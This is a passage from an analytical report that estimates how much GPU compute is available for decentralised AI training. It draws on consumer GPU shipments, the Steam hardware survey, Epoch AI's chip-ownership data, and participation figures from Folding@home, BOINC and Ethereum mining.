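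The central case rounds these averages to 60, 30 and 50 TFLOP/s. Shops keep selling older models after a new series comes out, which biases the averages upward. The list also leaves out some of the fastest cards because too few people own them, which biases the averages downward. The estimate treats AMD's cards, which made up 8% of shipments in mid-2026, as equal to NVIDIA's cards from the same period.

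**Laptops.** Jon Peddie Research's card count excludes laptop GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA shipped about 6.1 million of them in the second quarter of 2026, or 0.54 for every desktop GPU. But in Steam's top 30, models labelled as laptop GPUs are only a fifth as common as the others. The central case assumes 0.4 laptop GPUs per desktop card, each with half the average desktop speed.

Put together, the central case looks like this:

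| When bought | Main NVIDIA series | Still working | Average speed (TFLOP/s) | Total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to September 2020 | GTX 10, GTX 16, RTX 20 | 25 million | 10 | 0.25e21 |
| October 2020 to 2022 | RTX 30 | 67 million | 30 | 2.01e21 |
| 2023 and 2024 | RTX 40 | 64 million | 50 | 3.20e21 |
| January 2025 to September 2026 | RTX 50 | 80 million | 60 | 4.80e21 |
| Laptops, all years | All | 94 million | 22 | 2.05e21 |
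| Total | | 330 million | | 12.3e21 |

The low and high cases change several assumptions at once:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average life of a card | 4.5 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| Working desktop cards | 178 million | 236 million | 314 million |
| Desktop speeds | 20% lower | As above | 20% higher |
| Laptop GPUs per desktop card | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.54 |
| Laptop speed relative to desktop average | 40% | 50% | 60% |
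| Total at 16 bits (FLOP/s) | 7.6e21 | 1.23e22 | 1.82e22 |
| H100e at 16 bits | 7.7 million | 12.4 million | 18.4 million |

At 8 bits, the H100e figures would be about twice as high, for the reasons given in the previous section.

How long cards last matters less than AI Impacts' wide range would suggest. Raising the average life from 4.5 to 8 years adds 76% to the number of desktop cards but only 31% to their computing power, because the extra cards are old and slow. For the same reason, raising the guess of 40 million cards a year before 2023 to 50 million would add only about 5% to the central total. Almost half of the desktop total comes from cards less than two years old, and the shipment figures for those years are the best available.

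The two methods agree reasonably well. The shipment method gives about 2.3e21 FLOP/s for early 2023 at 32-bit precision, which is within AI Impacts' range but about 40% below its best guess. The gap may be partly because AI Impacts included data-centre chips and revenue from built-in graphics.

The stock should keep growing even though sales are falling. Jon Peddie Research expects annual shipments to drop to 33.6 million cards by 2028, according to IT之家. At 60 TFLOP/s per card, shipments at that level would still add about 2 million H100e a year, not counting laptops, and the cards that wear out would mostly be slower.

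### Where the estimate could be wrong

The biggest uncertainty is how many of these cards are in working computers. PC Invasion (2022) put Steam's active users at over 120 million. If each user had one machine, and about four-fifths of those machines had a separate graphics chip, there would be about 96 million GPUs, compared with 330 million in the central case.

Steam may have grown since 2022, and many people with graphics cards don't use it, which would explain some of the difference. The central case also counts cards that owners have replaced and stored. These belong in the installed stock because they still work, but they could not join a network unless someone put them back into a computer. Nobody records how many owners store, resell or throw away their old cards. At the same average speed, 96 million GPUs would hold about 3.6 million H100e, which is a sensible lower bound for the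 machines that people actively use for games.

The Steam survey samples people who play games, but the estimate has to cover everyone who owns a card. Office workers and designers may own quite different models, and the survey can't be used to check this. PC Gamer also points out that Valve doesn't publish how many machines it samples or how it chooses them.

Steam's survey results also vary widely from month to month. The RTX 5070's share fell from 5.86% to 3.56% between September and October 2026, according to Windows Central's *Windows 10 is losing Steam gamers* (2026). That drop of about two-fifths is too large to be explained by owners getting rid of their cards. Gerke (2026), in *RTX 3060 erobert sich den ersten Platz von der RTX 5070 zurück*, attributes it mainly to a change in who took part, because the share of users with Steam set to Simplified Chinese fell by 9.4 percentage points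 in the same month. Valve doesn't weight the results by region to correct for such changes, according to Tamindir's *RTX 3060, Steam'de Yeniden Zirveye Çıktı* (2026).

This instability has a limited effect on the total because the estimate takes the number of cards from shipments and uses the survey only for the mix of models within each generation. If it had also used September's survey for the mix across generations, it would have greatly overstated how common the newest cards were.

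The estimate is less reliable for laptops because the same model name can refer to very different hardware. The laptop RTX 4090 has 9,728 arithmetic units, compared with 16,384 in the desktop card. Laptop manufacturers also choose how much power the chip gets, so two laptops with the same GPU can run at different speeds. The central estimate uses half the desktop average for laptops as a rough allowance for both effects. Laptops account for about a sixth of the central total, so even a large error in their figure would not change the total much.

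"Consumer" is also an imprecise category. The shipment figures count what manufacturers sell, and some buyers of gaming cards are companies that put several in one machine for AI work. Professional workstation cards often use the same chips as gaming cards. Jon Peddie Research's figures do not show how large these groups are. A rack of RTX 4090s in an office would count as consumer hardware in the estimate, but it would be more useful to a training network than the same cards spread over many homes, because the cards in the rack share a fast local connection and can run all day.

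Consumer GPUs are unlikely to be counted again in the data-centre stock, because Epoch AI excludes gaming GPUs from its AI-chip totals, while noting that some AI practitioners use them. It also excludes the L40, a lower-grade data-centre card, so a few chips may be missing from both counts. At 16-bit precision, the central estimate for consumer GPUs is somewhat below the 15.7 million H100e of AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide in its 2025 analysis of decentralised training.

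### How much is in cards with enough memory?

Steam's survey figures for graphics memory are unreliable. In October 2026, 26.35% of machines had 16 GB of graphics memory, according to Gerke. A month later the figure was 17.07%, according to IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026), while the 8 GB and 12 GB groups had each grown by about 8 percentage points. No market replaces so many cards in a month, so the change can't be a sign that new mainstream cards are spreading quickly, as IT之家 suggests.

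A reporting error is much more likely. HotHardware suspected a quirk in the survey when 16 GB first became the most common size, since cheaper and older cards dominate the list of models. Graphics built into a processor borrow the computer's main memory, and the survey may be counting that as graphics memory. According to PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings* (2026), Valve had already fixed a bug in early 2026 that misreported the memory of some cards, and changed the survey to record whichever graphics device in a machine has the most memory. That change may have made the error worse for machines with both a graphics card and built-in graphics.

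Counting GPUs by model is safer because each model's memory is public. Each model's contribution to the total is its share of machines multiplied by its speed. In the central case, a GPU averages 37 TFLOP/s. If four-fifths of the machines in the Steam survey have a separate GPU, every 100 machines surveyed hold about 3,000 TFLOP/s.

For cards with at least 16 GB, the main NVIDIA models with published shares are:

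- the RTX 5070 Ti, with 1.78% of machines in July 2026, according to Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* (2026)
- the RTX 5080, with 1.84% in November, according to The Geek's *GeForce RTX 5070 стала самой популярной видеокартой Steam. RTX 3060 потеряла лидерство*
- the RTX 5090, with 0.36% in November 2025, according to HotHardware's *GeForce RTX 5070 Cracks Top 10 GPU List In Steam Survey* (2025)
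- the RTX 5060 Ti and 4060 Ti, with 2.40% and 2.36% in Club386's figures. NVIDIA sells both in 8 GB and 16 GB versions, and the calculation assumes an even split.

Together these contribute about 550 of the 3,000 TFLOP/s, or 18%. Adding AMD's two most common 16 GB cards would raise this to about 25%, if they are as fast as NVIDIA's cards at similar prices. The December list omits the RTX 4080, the RTX 4090 and several other models, so each was in less than about 0.8% of machines, but they are fast enough to bring the share to roughly a third. Cards with at least 16 GB therefore hold roughly 2.2 to 4.1 million of the 12.4 million H100e.

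The figure for 24 GB is much less certain. The minimum is 2.5% of the total, from the RTX 5090 alone. The maximum is 15%, which adds the survey's 24 GB group (2.32% of machines in November 2026) and assumes that this share is accurate and that every card in the group is as fast as an RTX 4090. The range is therefore about 0.3 to 1.9 million H100e, in a small minority of the world's gaming machines.

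Memory totals matter because of the limits described in the previous section. If a training method needs 24 GB of memory in each machine, at least 85% of consumer computing power is unusable, even if the owners are willing to contribute it.

### Consoles, Apple computers and built-in graphics

Three other kinds of consumer hardware are best left out of the total because they are harder to use and there is less evidence about them.

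Sony has sold more than 80 million PlayStation 5 consoles, each with a GPU rated at 10.3 TFLOP/s at 32 bits. If they all still work, and if they run no faster in 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit accumulation, they hold about 0.8 million H100e. But consoles normally run only software their manufacturer has approved, so a training network would need Sony's cooperation to use them.

Older Macs would add little computing power. As an illustration rather than a count, 100 million Macs with the M1's GPU, at 2.6 TFLOP/s each, would hold only 0.26 million H100e. The newer M5 is about six times faster, so the same number of M5 machines would hold about 1.5 million. Macs matter more for their memory than their speed, because the GPU shares the computer's main memory and can hold a larger AI model than many gaming cards can.

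Built-in graphics chips are by far the most numerous. Tom's Hardware's *Discrete graphics card sales hit four-year record despite soaring memory prices* (2026) puts shipments of all PC graphics processors at 75.5 million in the second quarter of 2026, of which about 20 million were separate GPUs. Peddie (2026), in *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter*, forecasts an installed base of 3 billion PC graphics processors of all kinds by 2029. That implies a working life of about ten years, twice what the same firm's forecasts imply for graphics cards, so at least one of these lifetimes is probably wrong.

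Assuming an average of 1 TFLOP/s each, 2.5 billion built-in chips would hold about 2.5 million H100e. A network would need 1,000 of them to match one H100 on paper. They would contribute even less to training in practice, because they share memory and memory bandwidth with the rest of the computer.

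## How much do small and medium data-centre clusters hold?

A reasonable guess is that small and medium clusters (below about 10,000 H100e) held 1 to 2.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, though the available data are not enough to determine the actual figure. These clusters are only part of the AI computing power outside the five biggest cloud and internet companies, which totalled about 5.8 million H100e, roughly half the central estimate for consumer GPUs.

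The 5.8 million comes from estimating how many AI chips the world has bought and subtracting those that the five companies own.

### Counting AI chips from sales revenue

Chipmakers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI works backwards from their revenue. For Nvidia, the largest seller, the calculation has three steps:

1. Take the revenue from AI processors and servers that Nvidia reports each quarter, and remove the 1 to 5% that comes from software and cloud services. This revenue was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025.
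2. Divide it among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors about each quarter's sales.
3. Divide each model's revenue by its average price to get the number of chips.

Prices are a large source of uncertainty because Nvidia sells some chips separately and others inside complete servers, and gives big customers discounts. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 or H200 cost $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024. For the same revenue, the estimated number of chips is 28% higher at the bottom of that range than at the top.

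Epoch AI could check the result against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so its combined count is about 2% too low. The error in computing power is larger because the model undercounts Blackwell chips, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100e. Huang's figures come to 11.5 million H100e and the model's to 10.7 million.

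The check is not fully independent. Epoch AI raised its price assumptions for Hopper chips in 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's figures, which brought the model closer to them.

Other companies disclose less. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue, and the price per chip from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon's Trainium2 chip, Epoch AI first estimated 2.5 million units, mainly from evidence about two large data centres. Amazon then announced that it had 1.4 million. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips have a 90% confidence interval of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, which would have been too narrow to include Amazon's figure.

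Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) put the world total at more than 15 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives about 20 million for all chips sold by the end of 2025, though some of these had not yet been installed. About 16 million H100e were running by then if chips take three months to start running after sale, or about 12 million if they take six.

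### Subtracting the largest owners

Epoch AI assigns chips to owners using Nvidia's statements to investors, analysts' estimates and companies' capital spending. It finds that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, which it calls hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Everyone else therefore owned:

20 million × (1 − 0.71) = 5.8 million H100e

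Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the hyperscalers' share as "over 70%", which matches. Two lower figures need explaining.

One estimate of the hyperscalers' share is around 60%, but it covers only Nvidia chips. The hyperscalers also own nearly all of Google's TPUs (almost 4 million H100e) and Amazon's Trainium2 chips (about 0.9 million H100e). If they own 60% of the remaining 15.1 million H100e as well, they hold about 14 million, or 70% of the total.

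An Epoch AI newsletter gives the other figure, "about two-thirds". It also gives a lower share for the start of 2024, about 60% instead of 63%, so it is probably based on a different version of the data. If two-thirds is right, other owners had 6.7 million H100e.

The total and the share have to come from the same quarter. The January announcement probably covers chips sold up to about September 2025, since Epoch AI estimates sales by then at about 16 million H100e. Applying the fourth-quarter share to 15 million would give 4.4 million, which is about 25% too low.

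The 5.8 million figure is also out of date. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to grow two- to threefold in 2026. If the hyperscalers keep a 71% share, other owners will have 12 to 17 million H100e by the end of 2026. The estimate for consumer GPUs is for September 2026, so comparing it with 5.8 million makes data centres look smaller than they are. Nvidia said its other customers led growth in the quarter ending January 2026, so the hyperscalers' share may also have fallen.

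### Who owns the rest

Epoch AI has separate estimates for some of the other owners at the end of 2025:

| Owner | H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies | 1.0 million | Just over 5% of the world total, official purchases only |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | Includes chips awaiting installation |
| xAI | 0.55 million | Capacity of its two main sites |
| Everyone else | 3.4 million | What is left of the 5.8 million |

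CoreWeave is the largest of the neoclouds, newer and smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Others include Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and at least dozens more. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia chips in the last row. But CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 neoclouds in the US and Europe combined. If so, those 15 own less than 0.85 million H100e between them. For neoclouds to own most of the 3.4 million, even smaller neoclouds or those in other regions would have to own a lot of it.

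State-backed projects overlap with the neoclouds. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing capacity that governments outside the US promote, and it earned 15% of its data-centre revenue from such projects in 2025. Most of the customers are in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. Companies usually own the chips, so adding a separate figure for governments would count many chips twice.

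Some businesses buy their own chips to have more control or to keep data private. Their holdings can be large; Tesla reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025. Research organisations such as the US national laboratories also run large clusters for scientific simulation and AI.

The last row also includes chips smuggled into mainland China, which Epoch AI estimates at 0.3 to 1.6 million H100e in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia had already sold these chips, so they are in the world total, but Epoch AI leaves them out of its main figure for Chinese companies. They could make up from a tenth to almost half of the 3.4 million, and their owners have good reason to keep them hidden.

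### Why small clusters hold less than 5.8 million

A company outside the top five can still have very large sites. CoreWeave had 850 megawatts of data-centre capacity running at the end of 2025, with about 781,000 H100e installed. It would have to spread that evenly across at least 78 sites to keep each within the 10,000 limit. xAI has almost all of its chips in two data centres in the Memphis area.

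Even fairly small companies now build clusters above the limit. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, lists the AI company Mistral's 13,800-GPU cluster in France. It uses Blackwell chips, so it holds about 34,000 H100e. The index also lists small clusters, including one with 1,024 GPUs at E2E Networks in India and one with about 1,000 at SK Telecom. If they also use Blackwell chips, each holds about 2,500 H100e, and it would take nearly 1,400 such clusters to hold 3.4 million H100e.

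The subtraction removes any small sites that hyperscalers may have along with their large ones, so the 5.8 million is an upper limit only for clusters that belong to other organisations. The organisers of a decentralised training run could rent chips from most hyperscalers, but that would not add hardware from independent owners.

Leading AI developers also already use much of the capacity outside the hyperscalers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, and CoreWeave is one of the suppliers. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e, more than half of xAI's total in the table.

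### What cluster databases show about size

The direct way to measure small clusters would be to list every cluster in the world and add up the capacity of those below 1,000 H100e and those below 10,000 H100e. Epoch AI has two databases that might help, but neither covers small clusters well.

Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, lists more than 500 clusters and gives their size in H100e. Epoch AI found them through news articles, company announcements, supercomputer rankings and rental marketplaces. It estimates that the dataset covered 10 to 20% of the world's GPU-cluster performance in March 2025. It has since marked the dataset as deprecated.

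Sorting the list by size would not show how much of the world's computing power is in small clusters, because the list includes only clusters with high theoretical performance relative to others of their time. Small clusters are also less likely to appear in the news.

Epoch AI nevertheless believes that the overall distribution is "broadly representative". That may be true of countries, where the paper finds that the US has about 75% of total performance and China 15%. It is unlikely to be true of sizes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that small clusters hold 40% of the world's computing power, and that the list covers 2.5% of it but 25% of the computing power in large clusters:

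| | Share of the world's computing power | Coverage | Share that the list captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large clusters | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Small clusters | 40% | 2.5% | 1% |
| All | 100% | | 16% |

Overall coverage would be 16%, well within Epoch AI's range. But small clusters would make up only a sixteenth of the list's computing power, when their true share is two-fifths.

The newer database, Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, uses satellite images and building permits. In September 2026, its 86 sites held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's estimate for 3 December is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. Most of the sites are very large. A later count of 99 sites put their combined capacity at 20.4 gigawatts, an average of about 206 megawatts each.

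The other 54% includes large sites that Epoch AI hasn't found or analysed, so it doesn't measure how much small clusters hold. Epoch AI warns that sites below 100 megawatts "could add up to significant levels of AI compute". But a 100-megawatt site with recent Nvidia chips could hold about 60,000 H100e, six times the limit for a medium cluster, so even a complete count of those sites wouldn't show how much small and medium clusters hold.

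Any figure for small and medium clusters therefore depends on a guess about how the 3.4 million H100e in the last row of the ownership table is spread across sites. If between a quarter and three-quarters of it is in clusters below 10,000 H100e, those clusters hold 0.9 to 2.6 million H100e. Smaller sites owned by CoreWeave and Chinese companies would add to this. Smuggled chips would reduce how much a network could realistically reach. There isn't enough evidence to give even a rough range for clusters below 1,000 H100e.

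### What the sales count misses

Several gaps in Epoch AI's sales data hardly affect the world total but matter more for small clusters, which are more likely to use old or unusual hardware.

**Older chips.** The data leave out older chips because they start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for most other makers. Nvidia began shipping the A100 in June 2020. If its A100 sales before 2022 brought in $11.3 billion, as much as all its AI processors did in the year to January 2023, then at $10,000 to $15,000 each it sold 0.75 to 1.1 million chips, or about 0.24 to 0.36 million H100e. This is less than 2% of the world total but could add substantially to the 0.9 to 2.6 million H100e in small and medium clusters, if most of these chips still work and are in such clusters.

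Epoch AI's chip counts omit Nvidia's L40, a lower-grade chip, but its model still includes the revenue from L40 sales and in effect counts it as revenue from H100s. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023, enough to buy 65,000 to 98,000 H100s at Epoch AI's price for that year. The total is therefore not necessarily too low, but it misrepresents which chips the owners have.

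CoreWeave's early fleet is an example of what smaller operators may own. It had 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022. Epoch AI infers from their low power use that they were a mix of A100s, L40s, older A40s and RTX cards, but leaves them out of its CoreWeave estimate because it can't tell how many there were of each.

The world total includes recent AI chips that universities have bought, but the ownership data don't list universities separately. The total omits clusters that universities built before 2022 or from gaming and workstation cards. The cluster databases cover these machines only if they are unusually large.

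Epoch AI overcounts chips in use because it doesn't subtract those that owners have retired, although it puts a typical lifespan at 3 to 6 years. This has little effect on the total because most chips are less than two years old, but it could matter more for small clusters if their chips are older.

### How much of it is idle?

A network could use small clusters without displacing other work only when their chips would otherwise be idle. The closest evidence comes from large data centres, which on average use only 60 to 80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. The share of idle chips could be higher than the remaining 20 to 40%, because idle chips still draw some power, or lower, because working chips often draw less than their maximum.

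CoreWeave's revenue gives another hint about how heavily its chips are used. Epoch AI calculated that the company would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025 if customers had rented its chips 80% of the time, at $2 an hour for each Hopper chip and $3 for each Blackwell. Actual revenue was close to that, at $5.1 billion. But Epoch AI assumed the 80% to check its chip count, and other combinations of price and rental time fit equally well. If prices were 18% higher, for example, 70% would match the actual revenue. Customers can also leave rented chips idle, which revenue doesn't measure.

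Similar figures for small clusters are hard to find. A university or a business that buys chips for its own projects may leave them unused between projects, whereas a cloud company has a strong reason to rent out every chip it can. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, which suggests that cloud companies have little to spare. If a fifth of the computing power in small and medium clusters were idle at a typical moment, that would be 0.2 to 0.5 million H100e.

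## What share of owners would contribute, and how much of the time?

Past projects suggest that about one consumer GPU in 10,000 would join a training network run by volunteers, and perhaps one in 100 would join if the network paid. The volunteer figure is reasonably well supported, but the paid figure is mostly judgement, because the main precedent, Ethereum mining, paid GPU owners on terms that would be hard for an AI network to match.

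### What Folding@home's peak measures

Folding@home splits protein simulations into pieces called work units, which volunteers' computers download, complete and send back. In early 2020 it began studying the virus that causes COVID-19. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) report in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* that it then grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months. At the peak, about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million CPU cores were running simulations. A processor usually has several cores, so the number of computers was much smaller than the "4.8 million CPUs" that Kryś and colleagues write.

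Zimmerman and colleagues put the project's peak speed at 1.01e18 FLOP/s, whereas Epoch AI uses 2.43e18. Both figures come from counting devices and multiplying by an assumed speed for each, because the project could not measure volunteers' machines directly. Both are in "x86" FLOP/s, a converted unit that roughly doubles the total.

Folding@home's explanatory page *FLOPS* describes the conversion between native and x86 figures. A GPU can calculate an exponential in one native operation, but an ordinary x86 processor, the type in most PCs, needs about 20, so the x86 figure counts the GPU's one operation as 20. Such functions make up perhaps a tenth of the instructions in a protein simulation, and counting them this way roughly doubles a GPU's overall score. AI training consists mostly of multiplications and additions, which each count as one operation in either unit, so the native figure is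 the right one for AI.

Zimmerman and colleagues publish the speeds they assumed, which makes it possible to redo the calculation in native units:

| | Number | Native total (FLOP/s) | x86 total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 280,000 | 0.47e18 | 0.99e18 |
| CPU cores | 4.8 million | 0.06e18 | 0.06e18 |
| Total | | 0.53e18 | 1.05e18 |
| GPUs' share | | 88% | 94% |

The x86 total is slightly above the published 1.01e18, probably because the device counts are rounded. The last row reproduces the 94% GPU share that Kryś and colleagues deduce, and shows that this share depends on the conversion.

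The higher figure, 2.43e18, comes from the project's public statistics page. Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020) quotes the project's 13 April announcement of about 2.4e18. Volunteers in *Over 2 exaflops!*, a thread on the project's forum, noted that the statistics page also listed just over 1e18 in native units. Epoch AI does not mention the conversion from native units.

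The remaining difference comes from the counting period. Zimmerman and colleagues counted devices that took part during a three-day window, while the statistics page counted every device that had returned a work unit in the previous 50 days, so a volunteer who tried the software once and deleted it stayed in the total for seven weeks. Reinstalling or restarting the software could also create a duplicate. One volunteer with a single PC found that the project had recorded 13 active clients for him over 50 days, and three over the last seven days.

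Measured in native units and over three days, the peak was therefore about 0.53e18 FLOP/s, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's starting figure. But Zimmerman and colleagues deliberately assumed a low speed of 1.67 TFLOP/s per GPU. A GTX 980 from 2014 can reach 5 TFLOP/s, and hardware has improved since. At the 37 TFLOP/s estimated earlier for 16-bit work on today's average consumer GPU, 280,000 GPUs would have a combined peak speed of about 1e19 FLOP/s, or 10,500 H100e, which is four times Epoch AI's figure. The number of GPUs is therefore a much better guide to the size of a future pool than any of the speeds published in 2020.

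### How many owners took part

Calculating a participation rate requires the number of GPUs in use in 2020. That number was about 336 million, under the same assumptions about shipments, lifespans and laptops as the central estimate of the installed stock. A narrower denominator is the roughly 96 million GPUs that people actively use for games on Steam, though that figure is based on a 2022 user count.

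| Count of Folding@home GPUs | Number | Share of 336 million | Share of 96 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day window at the peak | 280,000 | 0.08% | 0.29% |
| 50 days to 25 March 2020 | 435,563 | 0.13% | 0.45% |
| 50 days to mid-April 2020 | about 650,000 | 0.19% | 0.67% |

*Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020) reproduces the second count from the project's statistics. The third is inferred from the 2.43e18 total, assuming GPUs supplied 94% of it. The three-day count is the best basis for estimating a pool because it leaves out most of the people who had already stopped contributing.

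Most of the larger numbers in press coverage measure something other than active participation. NSF's *Leading an army of citizen scientists in the fight against COVID-19* gives 4.5 million volunteers, over four times the million or so active devices. That figure probably includes everyone who had ever signed up. Using it instead of the three-day count would raise the participation rate sixteenfold.

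The denominators are also easy to mix up. The 0.08% rate is a share of about 330 million GPUs, while the 0.29% rate is a share of the 96 million on Steam. Applying 0.29% to the 330 million would give more than three times as many volunteers as Folding@home had.

### How fast participation rose and fell

NVIDIA reported in March 2020 that nearly 400,000 gamers had donated GPU time to Folding@home within a couple of days. The project's statistics are too coarse to confirm that pace. According to volunteers posting in *F@H OS Stats*, the total on the statistics page rose tenfold overnight, from 47,344 to 473,938 native TFLOP/s, when the project changed the page's format. Some of that jump was probably growth that the old page had been slow to show.

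The project could not use everyone who offered. In April, a volunteer calculated that its servers were handing out at most 130,000 work units an hour, too few to use even 1.5e18 x86 FLOP/s. Shortages of work may have put some people off, in which case the peak understates how many owners were willing. A training network would face a similar problem, since someone has to check each new machine and assign it useful work.

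The decline is harder to trace than the rise. Posts in the same forum thread reported the headline total falling from about 2.6e18 to 2.19e18 x86 FLOP/s, and one volunteer blamed warm weather. Because of the 50-day window, the true fall must have started earlier than the statistics show.

The number of Nvidia GPUs on the statistics page had fallen to about 220,000 by late August, according to later posts in *Over 2 exaflops!* (2020). Shilov's table lists 356,065 on 25 March, so the count fell by almost two-fifths in about five months, and by more from its April peak. It then nearly doubled to 423,000 in two weeks, but the whole increase was on Linux machines, and completed work did not rise to match. A site administrator attributed this to people running the software in containers, temporary software environments that registered as new computers each time they started. Counts from after August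 are therefore close to useless.

A large training run can take months, so the average number of GPUs over the run matters more than the number during the best three days. If Folding@home is typical, a network that recruits through a burst of publicity would probably lose a large share of its members before the run ends.

The pandemic was also an unusually strong reason to take part. Many people were at home, had little else they could do to help, and could see a direct connection between the simulations and a disease that threatened them. An AI project would have to give people a different reason to join. Folding@home had about 30,000 active devices just before it turned to COVID-19. Even if all of them were GPUs, they would have made up only 0.009% of the 2020 stock.

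### SETI@home and BOINC

Other volunteer projects suggest that Folding@home's level just before the pandemic is more representative than its peak. The most popular of them was SETI@home, which searched radio-telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life. Strasser, Tancoigne and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying online citizen science*, found that it gained 350,167 users in its first month in 1999 and over a million within six months. More than six million people had joined by the time it stopped in March 2020, but the number of active participants peaked in 2000 and declined from then on.

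SETI@home later ran on BOINC, a platform that lets volunteers donate computing time to many scientific projects. Strasser and colleagues found that total sign-ups for BOINC's ten largest projects had levelled off at around 6.4 million. They contrast this with wildlife-recording projects such as iNaturalist, which kept growing, so a general loss of interest in helping scientists does not explain the levelling off.

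Registered totals are a poor guide to how many machines are working. Rosetta@home, another protein project on BOINC, has about 4.5 million registered computers but only about 23,000 active ones, or 0.5%. Some of the rest are old machines whose owners have since registered replacements.

Few BOINC projects depend on GPUs, and those that do are small. GPUGRID, which simulates proteins, accepts only Nvidia GPUs, according to BOINC Synergy's *Active BOINC Projects*. GPUGRID's *View breakdown by BOINC version* listed 1,390 active Windows computers and 364 Linux ones in 2026. If each has one GPU, that is about one in 190,000 of the current stock. *View breakdown by BOINC version* for MilkyWay@home, an astronomy project, listed 11,618 active Windows computers.

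GPUGRID's membership is a realistic lower bound for a network that starts with no publicity and offers no payment. A better-known project might attract more volunteers, because GPUGRID is specialised and most gamers have never heard of it.

### How long volunteers' machines stay online

The usual figure for availability is the 65% average that Anderson reported for volunteer computers in 2011, but this is probably too high for gaming cards. The volunteer computing software BOINC was designed to run in the background on a computer's processor, where the owner would barely notice it. Training a model would use most of a graphics card's processing power and memory. The owner would have to stop the training to play a game, and might not want a card drawing several hundred watts in a bedroom overnight.

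Folding@home could not tell whether a volunteer's machine had been running all day or for two hours. Zimmerman and colleagues explain that machines contacted the servers only when they started or finished a work unit, which could take anything from tens of minutes to a few days. A contributor to another forum thread, *Statistics (not the usual...)*, pointed out that the statistics page showed what the project was capable of rather than what it was doing.

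In September 2020, a volunteer with eight Radeon VII cards, which had a combined peak of about 110 TFLOP/s, estimated that he was doing between 1/3,000 and 1/5,000 of the project's work. Scaling up puts the project's real output at 0.33e18 to 0.55e18 native FLOP/s, about a third to a half of the capacity then listed. This is one person's estimate, and duplicates had started to inflate the list by then, but it is based on completed work.

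*A Performance/Cost Evaluation for a GPU-Based Drug Discovery Application on Volunteer Computing* reports that drug-discovery simulations averaging 2.5 hours on the researchers' own machines took up to 10.8 hours to come back from volunteers on the Spanish network Ibercivis. If the volunteers' GPUs were equally fast and the whole delay came from machines being switched off or busy, availability would be about 23%. Slower cards and queues probably explain part of the delay, so actual availability would be higher.

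Together these suggest that volunteers would contribute 20 to 65% of the time. A central value of 40% is just under ten hours a day, about what an owner would contribute by leaving the computer on overnight.

### Ethereum: what happened when GPU owners were paid

Until September 2022, people could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum by using their GPUs to compete in a continuous guessing contest. The winner of each round recorded the latest transactions and received new coins plus fees. A GPU's chance of winning was proportional to its hash rate, the number of guesses it made per second.

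Miners did not have to register their cards, but the network's total hash rate was public. Dividing the total by the hash rate of one card gives the number of cards. In the months before mining ended, the network made roughly 900 trillion guesses per second. The result depends on which card was typical:

| If every miner had used | Guesses per second per card | Implied number of cards |
|---|---|---|
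| Radeon RX 580 (2017) | about 30 million | 30 million |
| RTX 3060 Ti (2020) | about 60 million | 15 million |
| RTX 3080 (2020) | about 100 million | 9 million |

Miners used a mixture of cards, so 15 million is a reasonable middle value. Some of the guesses came from machines built only for mining, and accounting for these would lower all three estimates. The range of 9 to 30 million cards is 3 to 9% of a stock of 336 million GPUs, and the middle value is 4.5%. Ethereum had about 50 times as many GPUs as Folding@home at its peak.

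That comparison is the best evidence that payment matters far more than goodwill, but payment would achieve less for AI training than the comparison suggests, for four reasons.

- Many of the cards were not in gamers' computers. Companies and individuals bought them for mining and ran them in racks, often in warehouses. Payment had increased the number of cards in the world as well as the share that took part.
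- Ethereum did not need customers. It paid miners partly in newly created coins, whose price depended on what investors thought the currency would be worth. A training network has to find someone who will pay for the model, or persuade investors to value its own coins in the same way.
- Mining was easy to join. Each card worked alone, needed only a few gigabytes of memory and exchanged very little data, so a slow home connection was no obstacle.
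- Payment stopped for every miner at once when Ethereum changed to a system that does not use mining. A pool that exists because of payment can disappear even faster than one based on enthusiasm.

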